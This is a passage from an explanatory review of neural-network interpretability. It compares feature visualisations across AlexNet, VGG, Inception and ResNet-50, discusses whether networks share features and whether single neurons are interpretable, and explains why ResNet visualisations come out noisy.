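| Number of convolutional layers from the input | conv3_1 |
| Receptive field | conv5_2 |
| Stride | conv5_1 to conv5_3 |
| Complexity of the feature visualisations | conv4_3 and conv5_1 |
| Look of the reconstructed photographs | conv5_1 to conv5_3 |

The name "conv5" depends only on where the designers put their pooling steps, so comparing "the conv5 features" of AlexNet and VGG-16 can give different results depending on which of the three VGG-16 layers with that name the author picked.

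### Sharper images and tiny blobs

VGG-M's images are sharper than AlexNet's, both for single classes and in reconstructions. Mahendran and Vedaldi expected this because VGG-M has more filters and applies its first-layer filters at a smaller stride. The cleaner images from Zeiler and Fergus's redesigned network give this explanation some support. But Zeiler and Fergus changed filter width and stride together, and VGG-M also has more filters, so neither comparison isolates the effect of stride.

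VGG-16's visualisations contain still more fine detail, in particular tiny blobs. Mahendran and Vedaldi think these blobs probably excite the very small filters in the first layers. If so, readers can learn something about conv1 from the blobs, but little about the later unit being visualised.

The blobs could also come from the path the gradient takes back through the network. Between conv5 and the pixels, it passes through four max-pooling steps in VGG-16 and two in AlexNet, and Muzellec and colleagues found that the share of fine detail in a gradient jumps at each such step. Testing an untrained copy of VGG-16 would help separate the two explanations, because any blobs that appeared there could not have been learned.

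In the reconstructions, VGG-16's last convolutional layers preserved details such as the fox's eyes and nose better than VGG-M's conv5. For conv5_1, however, the settings differed as well as the networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi gave the match to the photograph a weight of 100 for that layer but only 20 for VGG-M's conv5, which gives the prior more influence in VGG-M. The comparison with conv5_2 and conv5_3 is fairer because their weight was also 20.

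### Larger objects

The images for whole classes differ in scale. All three networks produce scrambled animal parts, but in VGG-16 the parts are much larger, large enough to show the pattern of a bird's feathers or a frog's rough skin. Reconstructions from VGG-16's fc7 also made a monkey's eye about 20% bigger than in the original photograph, and the patches in a piece of abstract art about 70% bigger. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that VGG-16 favours large objects because it represents fine texture better.

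Another possible explanation is training. ksimonyan's release note for the public copy of VGG-16, *ILSVRC-2014 model (VGG team) with 16 weight layers*, reports that the network was trained with scale jittering, which means resizing the photographs by varying amounts before cropping them. A 224-pixel-wide crop covers most of a photograph whose shorter side is 256 pixels, but less than half the width of one whose shorter side is 512, so the same dog fills twice as much of the crop's width in the larger version. AlexNet's training crops came from photographs resized to 256 pixels.

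A network that has learned to give a monkey the same class at several sizes may respond about equally well to a normal eye and an enlarged one. The prior could then favour the enlarged eye, because it penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and a large smooth shape has fewer of these than several small ones. If so, the zoomed-in objects come from the training procedure and the prior together, and a VGG-16 trained at a single scale would produce smaller ones. Present evidence does not decide between the two explanations, but the second is a reminder that networks trained on the same images can still differ in how they were trained.

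### Colour and the missing normalisation layers

The images from VGG-16's convolutional layers have more saturated colours than those from the other networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi say this is probably due to the lack of normalisation.

There is a sensible mechanism behind the suggestion. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) gives a formula for this kind of layer, called local response normalisation:

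normalised activation = a / (1 + α × S)^β

Here a is the neuron's activation, and S is the sum of the squared activations at the same position in a few adjacent channels, including the neuron's own. The constants α and β are fixed before training. For example, if α = 1, β = ½ and the other channels have zero activation, an activation of 1 becomes 0.71, 2 becomes 0.89 and 10 becomes 0.995. Making the image's colours ten times as strong then raises the output by only 40%, whereas it would rise tenfold without normalisation.

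So during activation maximisation, strong colours can increase the activation more in VGG-16 than in AlexNet. The prior limits these colours with a penalty that rises steeply with a pixel's intensity and a hard maximum on that intensity.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also use the missing normalisation to explain the opposite observation, that VGG-16's colours are more "washed out" in the class images. They may have had a single effect in mind and described it loosely. But as written, they attribute both stronger and weaker colours to one cause, and the mechanism above explains only the stronger ones. Something else would have to change between conv5 and the logits, and they do not say what.

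Colours can differ for other reasons too. Mahendran and Vedaldi replaced an earlier version of their intensity penalty partly because it treated red, green and blue separately and might have biased the colours slightly. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compared two small VGG-style networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. One network had special neurons for detecting edges, and the other, an ordinary network, gave more vibrant images with larger areas of solid colour. Because the comparison varied how the networks capture edges, it suggests that a difference in vividness need not be due to normalisation. It may mean that one network relies more on colour to tell classes apart.

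Oddly, some reconstructions from VGG-16's fully connected layers also contain large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi think these come from the network, since their prior smooths all three colour channels equally. This argument is stronger than the one about normalisation because it rules out a specific alternative, that the prior caused the green areas.

### Settings adapted to each network

Mahendran and Vedaldi adapted the activation scaling and the random shifts to each network. Each adaptation solves one problem but leaves another.

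Part of the scaling is dividing the unit's activation by M, its largest activation on ImageNet's validation photographs. Suppose a unit in one network reaches 200 on its best photograph and a similar unit in another network reaches 2. Without this division, the same penalty would hardly affect the first unit's image but would dominate the second's. After it, both units reach 1, and the penalty has a comparable influence on each image.

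But M depends on a single photograph out of 50,000. If an unusual photograph doubles M for one unit, the weight of that unit's activation halves, and its visualisation becomes smoother for reasons unrelated to what the unit usually detects. M is also measured on photographs, and a computed image can activate a unit far above M. This happens more easily in a network without normalisation, where activations keep growing with contrast. The scaling therefore doesn't remove the advantage that strong colours have in VGG-16.

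For the random shifts, the rule of a quarter of the stride gives these largest values:

| Layer or group | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0 pixels | 0 pixels |
| conv2 | 1 | 0 |
| conv3 | 3 | 0 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 |
| conv5 | 3 | 3 |
| fc6 to fc8 | 7 | 7 |

The shift is adapted because its effect depends on its size relative to the distance between neighbouring positions in a layer's grid. Three pixels are less than a fifth of that distance in AlexNet's conv3, where the stride is 16, but three quarters of it in VGG-16's conv3, where the stride is 4. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose to equalise the shifts relative to the grid, so the shifts in pixels differ.

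The images for VGG-16's first three groups were made without random shifts, so some of their tiny blobs may be there because no shifts removed them. The comparison of complexity also involves different shifts, up to 3 pixels for AlexNet's conv5 but only 1 for VGG-16's conv4_3. Different shifts can't explain the larger objects in the class images, because the logits of both networks had the same shifts.

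Other settings, including the 300 optimisation steps, stayed the same. Using the same number of steps also biases the comparison if a deeper network needs more of them to reach an equally finished image. In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues still listed a method that gives faithful images across different architectures among the field's open challenges. Until there is one, the practical remedy is to compare the networks under several reasonable settings and trust the differences that appear under all of them.

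### Tracing photographs back through both networks

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing and Comparing AlexNet and VGG using Deconvolutional Layers*, compared the two designs with a different kind of picture. They used deconvolution, Zeiler and Fergus's method of tracing activations back to the pixels, which works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record which position supplied the maximum in each pooling window.
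2. Take the activations of the chosen layer.
3. At each pooling step on the way back, return every value to its recorded position and fill the other positions with zeros.
4. At each convolutional layer, set negative values to zero and apply the layer's filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, to estimate the activations underneath.
5. Continue until the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus kept one activation and set the rest of the layer to zero. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, describes using all of a layer's activations at once. The result shows what the whole layer retains of one photograph, whereas a feature visualisation shows what most activates a single unit, so the two can differ without contradicting each other.

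In VGG-16, the surroundings of the object faded from layer to layer, and the pictures from the last layer kept only the most distinctive parts. For a photograph labelled "mousetrap", only a mouse's head remained, presumably because mice and mousetraps often appear together. AlexNet's last convolutional layer kept more of the background in the four photographs that Yu and colleagues show for both networks. They also counted the activations that were exactly zero over the ImageNet validation photographs. The share of zeros rose with depth in both networks and was higher in VGG-16's late layers than in AlexNet's, which they interpret as a sign that VGG-16 is better at removing irrelevant information.

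The count alone can't establish that, because it doesn't include where in the photograph the zeros fall. Most of a layer's activations could be zero, and the rest could still respond to the grass behind a dog.

Their AlexNet also differed slightly from the usual one. They had retrained it without normalisation layers, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of the validation photographs, against 29.5% for VGG-16. They give the receptive field of its conv5 as 151 pixels instead of 163, which is consistent with pooling windows two positions wide instead of three. Because neither network had normalisation layers, normalisation cannot explain the difference in background.

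A more basic worry is that deconvolution can reproduce a photograph even when the network has learned nothing. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) applied it to a VGG-16 with random weights and a photograph of a tabby cat, and the output showed the cat in fine detail. They attribute this to the recorded pooling positions. Deconvolution passes through two pooling steps from AlexNet's conv5 and four from VGG-16's conv5_3, so it copies the photograph differently in the two networks.

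The visualisation from a trained VGG-16 reproduced only some patches of the photograph. To find out which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a given layer and left the later layers random. They used guided backpropagation, which is similar to deconvolution but also discards values wherever the ReLU was inactive in the forward pass. The visualisation reproduced less of the photograph as more convolutional layers were given trained weights. Loading trained weights into the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

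This partly supports Yu and colleagues, since it indicates that training teaches VGG-16's convolutional layers to filter out parts of a photograph. But the picture hardly changed when Nie and colleagues traced back the score for a different class, or when they made a barely visible change to a photograph of a panda that led the network to classify it as a "busby". So background in a deconvolution picture is weak evidence for Yu and colleagues' further claim that background often disturbs AlexNet's predictions.

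*Beyond saliency* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion with maps of the pixels most relevant to a classification. AlexNet labelled a red bus as a cinema, and its most relevant pixels lay partly on the bus and partly on the buildings behind it. VGG-16 recognised the bus, and its most relevant pixels all lay on the bus. However, the comparison used only photographs that AlexNet got wrong and VGG-16 got right. On photographs that only AlexNet got right, AlexNet might well look like the network that separates objects from their surroundings.

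Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoided this selection problem when demonstrating their FeatureVis software library. They applied guided backpropagation to two photographs, of a wombat and a space shuttle, that four networks had all classified correctly. The networks' ImageNet error rates were 41.8% for AlexNet, 34.2% for Inception-V1, 28.5% for VGG-16 and 23.4% for ResNet-101. The networks with lower error rates produced more sharply focused visualisations, most visibly for the shuttle.

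Grün and colleagues present this as an example of how pictures can help to explain performance, but it is weak evidence because it uses only two photographs and four networks that differ in nearly everything. Nie and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation depended least on the class of the methods they compared, so a crisp shuttle may reflect how well the architecture passes the photograph back more than what decided the label.

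### What a controlled experiment would vary

The colour explanation would be the easiest to test. An experimenter could train AlexNet and VGG-16 on the same crops, each with and without normalisation. If normalisation is responsible, removing it should make AlexNet's colours more saturated, and adding it should make VGG-16's less saturated. Saturation could be measured as each pixel's distance from grey. Each version would need several training runs from different random weights, because a difference between two single networks could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues have already shown that AlexNet can be trained without normalisation, but they used that network only for deconvolution, where much of the picture comes from the photograph.

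Testing whether scale jittering affects object size would mean varying the jittering while keeping the design fixed. For sharpness, a test would vary the first layer's stride but keep the width and number of filters the same. Chatfield and colleagues used the same procedure to train VGG-M and a faster network, CNN-F, whose first filters have the same width and stride as AlexNet's. Comparing VGG-M with CNN-F would therefore be cleaner than comparing it with AlexNet, although the two networks still differ in filter width, stride and number of filters all together.

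Depth is harder to isolate, because adding a convolutional layer usually enlarges the receptive field too. One way to avoid this is to add layers with 1×1 filters, which leave the receptive field unchanged but still combine the previous layer's outputs and apply another ReLU. If the images still became more complex, depth would be the likely cause. People who don't know which network produced each image should judge the complexity. They should see randomly chosen units from every layer, so that nobody has to decide in advance which layers correspond.

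## Whether different networks contain the same features

A feature here means a property of an image that a network detects, such as a curve at a certain angle, whether one unit detects it or several together. Neither pairing layers nor comparing feature visualisations can establish whether two networks detect the same features. No layer of VGG-16 corresponds to AlexNet's conv5 in every respect. Strides and settings also affect the visualisations, and two units with nearly identical visualisations can respond differently to most other images. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of shared features in the activations themselves.

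### The universality claim

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that analogous features form across different networks and tasks, and that similar weights connect them. They called this universality and presented it as one of three deliberately speculative claims. Their examples, both from early layers, are curve detectors, which respond to a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation, and high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a coarse pattern on one side of the receptive field and a fine one on the other. That contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

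The essay shows both kinds in AlexNet, Inception-V1, VGG-19 (a slightly deeper version of VGG-16) and a 50-layer ResNet. Olah and colleagues also saw a couple of such low-level features in Inception-V3 and in networks trained on scene photographs instead of ImageNet. These networks differ in depth, filter width and wiring, so the shared features are unlikely to be a quirk of one design.

The evidence is much more thorough for Inception-V1 than for the other networks. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) tested one of its curve units in several ways. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. Strong activations almost always came from curves. Weak activations were far more common and often came from images he had labelled as unrelated, although many of those contained faint curves. When the researchers weighted each image by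 its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Drawn curves could raise the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Visualisations still showed curves when the researchers also optimised them to differ from one another.

*Zoom In* does not report tests of this kind for the other networks, and it calls its comparative evidence "anecdotal". Better evidence, it says, would come from characterising several features carefully, showing that the same features form in many networks, and then checking whether the weights between them follow the same pattern. In Inception-V1, for example, a curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors along the path of its curve, and negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. Finding that arrangement in VGG-19 would be stronger evidence of a shared feature than finding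 another picture of a curve. Even then, curves are an easy case, because most image classifiers probably need to detect them. The claim is much less certain for units that respond to heads or wheels.

### Matching units by their activations

Another approach is to show two networks the same photographs and look for units whose activations rise and fall together. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared four networks based on AlexNet in this way. They had the same design and training photographs and differed only in their random starting weights, so any mismatch had to come from chance in training.

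Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between each unit in a layer of one network and each unit in the same layer of another. They then paired the units one to one to maximise the total correlation, and compared this with matching each unit to its most correlated unit in the other network, even if several units shared a match. When two units have the same best match, the one-to-one rule pairs one of them with a less correlated unit, which reveals units that have no counterpart of their own. Some units had close counterparts across networks, while others did not.

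They also tried to predict a unit in one network from a small number of units in another. This worked in the first two convolutional layers. In conv3 to conv5 the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of units used, and they could not fully explain why. Finally, they grouped units from both networks by how strongly their activations correlated. Small groups often covered the same range of patterns in both networks, although the individual units divided that range differently.

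A small example shows how this can mislead someone who compares pictures. Suppose two patterns, u and v, vary independently and equally across photographs. Network A has one unit for each. Network B has the units

b₁ = (u + v)/√2 and b₂ = (u − v)/√2

The best correlation between a unit in A and a unit in B is only 0.71, but the two networks hold the same information, because (b₁ + b₂)/√2 equals u exactly and (b₁ − b₂)/√2 equals v. Activation maximisation would show one pattern for a unit in A and both patterns overlaid for b₁. The visualisations therefore differ even though the networks have the same features when their units are taken in pairs.

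Conversely, a high correlation does not prove that two units detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body could correlate strongly and still differ in important ways. Suppose 100 photographs in a collection of 1,000 show dogs, and another 20 show other furry animals. A unit that switches on for all 120 furry animals and one that switches on only for the 100 dogs would have a correlation of 0.90. The units respond differently only to the 20 photographs of other animals, so they would look identical in a collection without such photographs.

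Later work extended matching to networks with different designs and training. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight models. Three were image generators, and the others were classifiers or had learned from captions or unlabelled images. The method brings two units' activation maps to the same size and correlates them, which compares where in an image the units respond as well as how strongly. It keeps units that are among each other's closest matches. The image generators let Dravid and colleagues display a shared unit directly in generated pictures, without activation maximisation. They found units for common visual concepts across all these kinds of model. Because the method searches for matches, it shows that shared units exist but gives much less evidence about how many units have no counterpart.

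*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that a feature must belong to one unit. Where an ordinary sparse autoencoder splits up the activity of one network, the universal version learns a single dictionary of components for several:

1. Take the activations that an image produces in one of the networks.
2. Translate them into a short list of active dictionary entries.
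3. Use that list to reconstruct the activations that the same image produces in every network, including the others.

A dictionary entry reduces the training loss more if it helps to reconstruct the activations of all the networks than if it helps with only one, so the method favours shared features. Thasarathan and colleagues applied it to three vision transformers, trained on class labels, on captions and on images alone. The shared entries ranged from colours and textures to parts of objects. The team also ran activation maximisation for the same entry in each network. Since the dictionary has already matched the feature, differences between those images have to come from how each network encodes it or from the optimisation. This is a better way to compare visualisations than choosing two units because their pictures look alike.

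### What one picture per unit leaves out

Units can also have matching pictures but different functions. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) explains this with two types of cell in the mammalian visual system. Simple and complex cells both respond to stripes of a certain width and angle, but a simple cell also requires the stripes to be in the right position, called their phase, while a complex cell accepts any phase.

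If φ is the difference between the phase of the stripes and the simple cell's preferred phase, idealised versions of the two responses are

simple cell: max(0, cos φ)

complex cell: cos² φ + sin² φ = 1

Shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle (90°) silences the simple cell and leaves the complex cell's response unchanged, yet activation maximisation produces a patch of stripes for either cell. If the complex cell responded equally to every phase, several runs from random noise would reveal the difference. A more realistic complex cell responds slightly more to some phases than others, perhaps with every phase giving at least 80% of the maximum response, and the runs then tend to converge on the single best phase.

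Cadena and colleagues therefore optimised a batch of images together. In the notation used for single visualisations, they maximised

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sums run over the images in the batch. P(xᵢ) is the probability of image xᵢ under a model of natural images, and α sets the strength of this prior. The last term favours a larger distance d between the two most similar images in the batch. Cadena and colleagues measured this distance in the activations of the preceding layer, so that the images would differ in more than pixel noise.

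The smallest distance between images works better here than the average. For example, six images of stripes for a complex cell could be split evenly between two opposite phases, or their phases could be spaced 60° apart around the full cycle. The average difference in phase between pairs is 108° in both cases, but the smallest is 0° in the first batch and 60° in the second. Only the second batch shows that the cell responds to every phase.

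If λ is too large, some of the images activate the unit only weakly. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues therefore repeatedly doubled λ from 0.02 to 20.48 and kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. These images show how much a picture can change while the unit still responds almost as strongly as it can.

For units in VGG-19's conv3_1 layer, rewarding variety increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of at least two and up to a hundred. All 256 units in that layer allowed more variety than units in a copy of the network with random weights, so this tolerance must come from training rather than from the architecture alone.

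Multifaceted feature visualisation, by contrast, found no noticeable facets in AlexNet's early layers, conv1 and conv2. VGG-19's conv3_1 has a receptive field only 24 pixels wide, less than half the width of AlexNet's conv2, so a small field evidently has room for variety, although not for several objects. The results may differ because the two studies used different networks, but starting from different photographs may also not have been enough to find facets in AlexNet.

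Cadena and colleagues describe two kinds of tolerance in VGG-19. Texture detectors respond to a repeated pattern wherever it falls. One responded to a dark grid of a certain scale, whatever the position or angle of its lines. Shape detectors respond to a pattern only in a particular place, but still respond when parts of it change locally. One responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, in various sizes and colours.

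To measure the first kind, they computed a texture twice as wide as the unit's receptive field and optimised it so that every crop would excite the unit. They then divided the average activation of the crops by the average activation of the batch images. The ratio is near 1 for a perfect texture detector. For the second kind, they averaged pairs of images from the batch and measured how much of the activation remained. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, and later layers had fewer texture detectors than earlier ones.

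Visualising a whole channel can hide what its individual units prefer, because maximising the channel's total activation favours a texture in which every crop activates the channel fairly well. One VGG-19 unit, visualised at a single position, preferred a circular pattern in its top right corner with rays pointing to the bottom left. The texture for the whole channel looked like a field of slanted edges, so a reader who saw only that picture would miss the circle.

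ResNet-50 differed sharply from VGG-19 on these measures. Almost none of its units were texture detectors, although it learned the same task about equally well and Cadena and colleagues chose early layers with receptive fields of similar size. Crops from the units' optimised textures hardly ever resembled the images in the batch, while averages of two batch images still excited the units strongly. The units were mostly tolerant of local changes to a shape and sensitive to its position. Ordinary activation maximisation would not have revealed this difference, because striped patches from the two networks look alike.

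The result limits how much a shared curve or edge detector can establish. *Zoom In* reports curve detectors in both VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The two findings are compatible because two networks can prefer the same patterns but differ in how strictly their units require each pattern to be in place.

Some of the difference may depend on the measurement, however. Cadena and colleagues found less variety in ResNet-50's batches, but this is hard to interpret because distances in the preceding layer are not on a common scale across networks. The crop ratio is more comparable because it divides one activation of a unit by another of the same unit. It still relies on the optimisation finding a good large texture, and a failed search would make a texture detector look like a shape detector. Sliding photographs of gravel or fabric past the units would avoid this problem. The cause of the difference is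 also unclear. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, but it also differs from VGG-19 in its first filters and normalisation, and the study did not vary these one at a time.

### Neurons or directions

All unit-by-unit comparisons assume that a unit is a sensible thing to compare. *Zoom In* gave an influential reason to doubt this by showing that one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of layer 4e in Inception-V1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and its feature visualisation shows eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork together. Olah and colleagues called such units polysemantic. If another network detects cats and cars with separate units, it has no single counterpart to unit 55, even though it detects the same things.

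They also described a car detector in layer 4c whose signal seemed to spread, in the next layer, over several units that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a later layer could still separate the two signals. On this account, a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many units, and a single unit may be an arbitrary mixture of features. Anthropic (2023) took the same view, writing that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", and used sparse autoencoders to find the directions.

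Curve detectors in Inception-V1 come in families that together cover the range of orientations, but the family in layer 3b has gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled in gaps. Someone comparing single units would have reported that Inception-V1 had no detectors for those orientations. Activation maximisation can visualise a direction by increasing the weighted sum of unit activations instead of the activation of one unit. In the example with u and v, it would recover the clean picture of u from network B.

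In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected its main examples. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and his colleagues misread both circuits. He writes that no later unit recovers the supposed car signal from the dog units, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the same form. He now thinks the cat faces and car fronts that activate the cat-and-car unit share a V-shaped outline. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision of the essay specified that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

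If the unit detects pointed outlines rather than cats and cars, its match in VGG-16 would be another unit for pointed outlines, not a cat unit and a car unit. Its responses to foxes and flames support this new description, since the old one doesn't predict them. But it is easy to find a shape that two groups of photographs share after seeing them. Showing the unit drawings of plain V shapes at different angles and widths, as *Curve Detectors* did with curves, would be a stricter test.

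Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one side of a neuron, so strong positive and strong negative activations count separately. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found that most neurons had either one function or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*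 (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a language model's output in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

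That neuron has a single output but two unrelated triggers. Feature visualisation shows only what triggers a neuron, so if a similar neuron in an image network served one function for the rest of the network, its visualisation could still mix unrelated objects. The result therefore supports studying neurons, but it doesn't show that their visualisations will be easy to read.

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters for matching features across networks because "pointed outlines" and "cats and cars" can describe the same activations, and the broader the label, the easier it is to find a unit in another network that fits it.

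For image classifiers, the most direct new evidence is Cammarata's retraining of Inception-V1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were messy again. So whether a late unit has an interpretable counterpart in another network depends partly on architecture, even when both networks were trained on the same images.

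He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. All were broadly legible, but their units differed in how specific they were. A small network might have one unit for many kinds of car where a larger one has a separate unit for each kind. One-to-one matching would pair the small network's car unit with one of the larger network's car units and count the rest as new features, even though the larger network's car units together cover much the same cars as the small network's single unit.

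## ResNet-50: noisy or clear depending on the settings and the training

ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately than VGG-16, but its feature visualisations are usually much harder to read. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that optimisation in frequency space works on VGG with about a dozen random transformations, but fails on newer designs however many are added. Researchers have obtained clear images from ResNet-50 by changing the prior, and also by changing how they trained the network, so noisy visualisations do not mean that it contains nothing readable.

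### Skip connections

ResNet-50 has 50 layers with weights. Its first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, and a max-pooling step follows. Then come 16 blocks of three convolutional layers each, and a last layer that outputs the logits. Every block has a skip connection, which carries the block's input around the three convolutions and adds it to their result:

output = ReLU(input + R(input))

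Here R stands for the three convolutions. If R is zero, an ordinary block passes its input on unchanged, so it only has to learn a correction to that input.

The addition also changes the gradient. Treat each block as acting on a single number, ignore the ReLU, and let a and b be the slopes of R in two successive blocks. Without skip connections, the slope through both blocks is ab. With them it is

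(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

The gradient now has four routes: around both blocks, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Sixteen blocks give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes. When a and b are small, ab is close to zero but the 1 remains, which is why skip connections make very deep networks trainable.

Three of ResNet-50's skip connections shrink the feature map using 1×1 filters that move two positions at a time, so they read only one position in four. Gradients that return through these connections reach only those positions, which could add a grid pattern to the image.

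### Proposed causes of the noise

Most research on why VGG behaves differently concerns style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. Like activation maximisation, it keeps a network's weights fixed and changes an image by gradient steps. But its goal is an image that produces activations like the photograph's in one layer and correlations between channels like the painting's in several layers.

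Style transfer works well with VGG networks and poorly with most others. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, reports Chris Olah's remark that feature visualisation also works well on VGG without the usual priors. The remark is informal, but it suggests that the two problems share a cause.

An early explanation was downsampling. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) says that AlexNet and Inception-V1 do worse than VGG because their first layer compresses the image strongly, with wide filters and a large stride. ResNet-50 also shrinks its maps early, reaching a stride of 4 after one convolution and one pooling step. Its map then holds about 200,000 numbers. VGG-16 reaches the same stride only after four convolutions, and its map holds about 400,000. Both maps hold more numbers than the input image, which has 150,528, so the count alone does not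 show that ResNet-50 has lost any detail.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) lists this explanation alongside another, that VGG's large size lets it keep information that other networks discard. The article tentatively adds its own explanation, that the checkerboard patterns in most modern networks' gradients could make the image harder to optimise. It also demonstrates successful style transfer on a network outside the VGG family, using frequency space and random transformations, so that network must have kept enough information about style. This result does not show that the checkerboard patterns caused the difficulty, because a change of settings can help for several reasons.

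The pooling experiment by Muzellec and colleagues changed one thing at a time, but VGG-16 gave similar results, so max-pooling by itself does not explain why ResNet-50's images are worse. When they removed the high frequencies from the gradient, it still predicted the network's response to small changes in the image almost as well as the full gradient did. Much of the fine detail therefore seems to matter little for small changes in general, but activation maximisation can still build it up by following the gradient over many steps.

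The most direct test of the design comes from Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*. They removed skip connections from one network and added them to another:

| Network | Skip connections | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fails |
| ResNet-50 with the skip connections removed | No | Much closer to VGG |
| The same, with VGG-like filters, blocks and pooling | No | Closer still |
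| The VGG-like version with skip connections put back | Yes | Worst of the four |

All four networks had random weights, so training could not have affected the outcome. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues added other parts of ResNet's design to VGG: batch normalisation, a first layer with 7×7 filters, and several kinds of 1×1 filter. These changes made much less difference than skip connections, both alone and in the combinations they tried.

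Wang and colleagues trace the failure to uneven activations. A block's input has usually just passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative. If a channel's activation is 10, only a correction of −10 removes it, and any positive correction makes it larger. In their random networks with skip connections, the largest activations grew with depth until a few channels dominated, while activations stayed fairly even in the networks without skip connections.

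Style transfer is sensitive to such peaks because it squares the activations and then squares the errors. If one channel has an activation of 8 and another an activation of 1, their squares are 64 and 1, and a 10% error in each square is 6.4 and 0.1. Squaring those errors gives 40.96 and 0.01, so the error in the strong channel counts 4,096 times as much. The optimisation therefore copies the few dominant patterns and neglects the rest.

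To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues smoothed the activations with a softmax before comparing them, without changing the network, and this time they included trained networks. Viewers judged which of two images looked more like the painting. They chose images from the trained ResNet-50 with smoothing over those without it in 83% of comparisons, and over images from VGG-19 without smoothing in 67%. Smoothing made almost no difference for VGG-19, where viewers chose the smoothed version in 52% of comparisons.

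This is good evidence about style transfer, but it does not carry over directly to feature visualisation, because activation maximisation raises the activation of one unit and does not compare squared activations across channels. Reconstructing a photograph from one layer is more similar to feature visualisation, and smoothing improved the pixel accuracy of those reconstructions only slightly, from 27.9 to 28.3 decibels.

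A direct test would be to train two networks that differ only in their skip connections and visualise both with the same settings. The comparison would also have to allow for differences in accuracy, which can be large. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 62% when Wang and colleagues merely moved its skip connections to before the preceding ReLU.

### Fixing the frequency spectrum

Fel and colleagues changed the prior instead of the network. They first measured the frequency content of the unreadable images, using the standard frequency-space method to make ten visualisations for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 logits and averaging their spectra. The visualisations had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in VGG or in LeNet, a small early network. Because they measured it in a transformer, it supports the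 same diagnosis for ResNet only indirectly.

"Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization" suggests that the standard method only slows the growth of fine waves, which eventually appear in the visualisations of very deep networks. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) stops them from growing.

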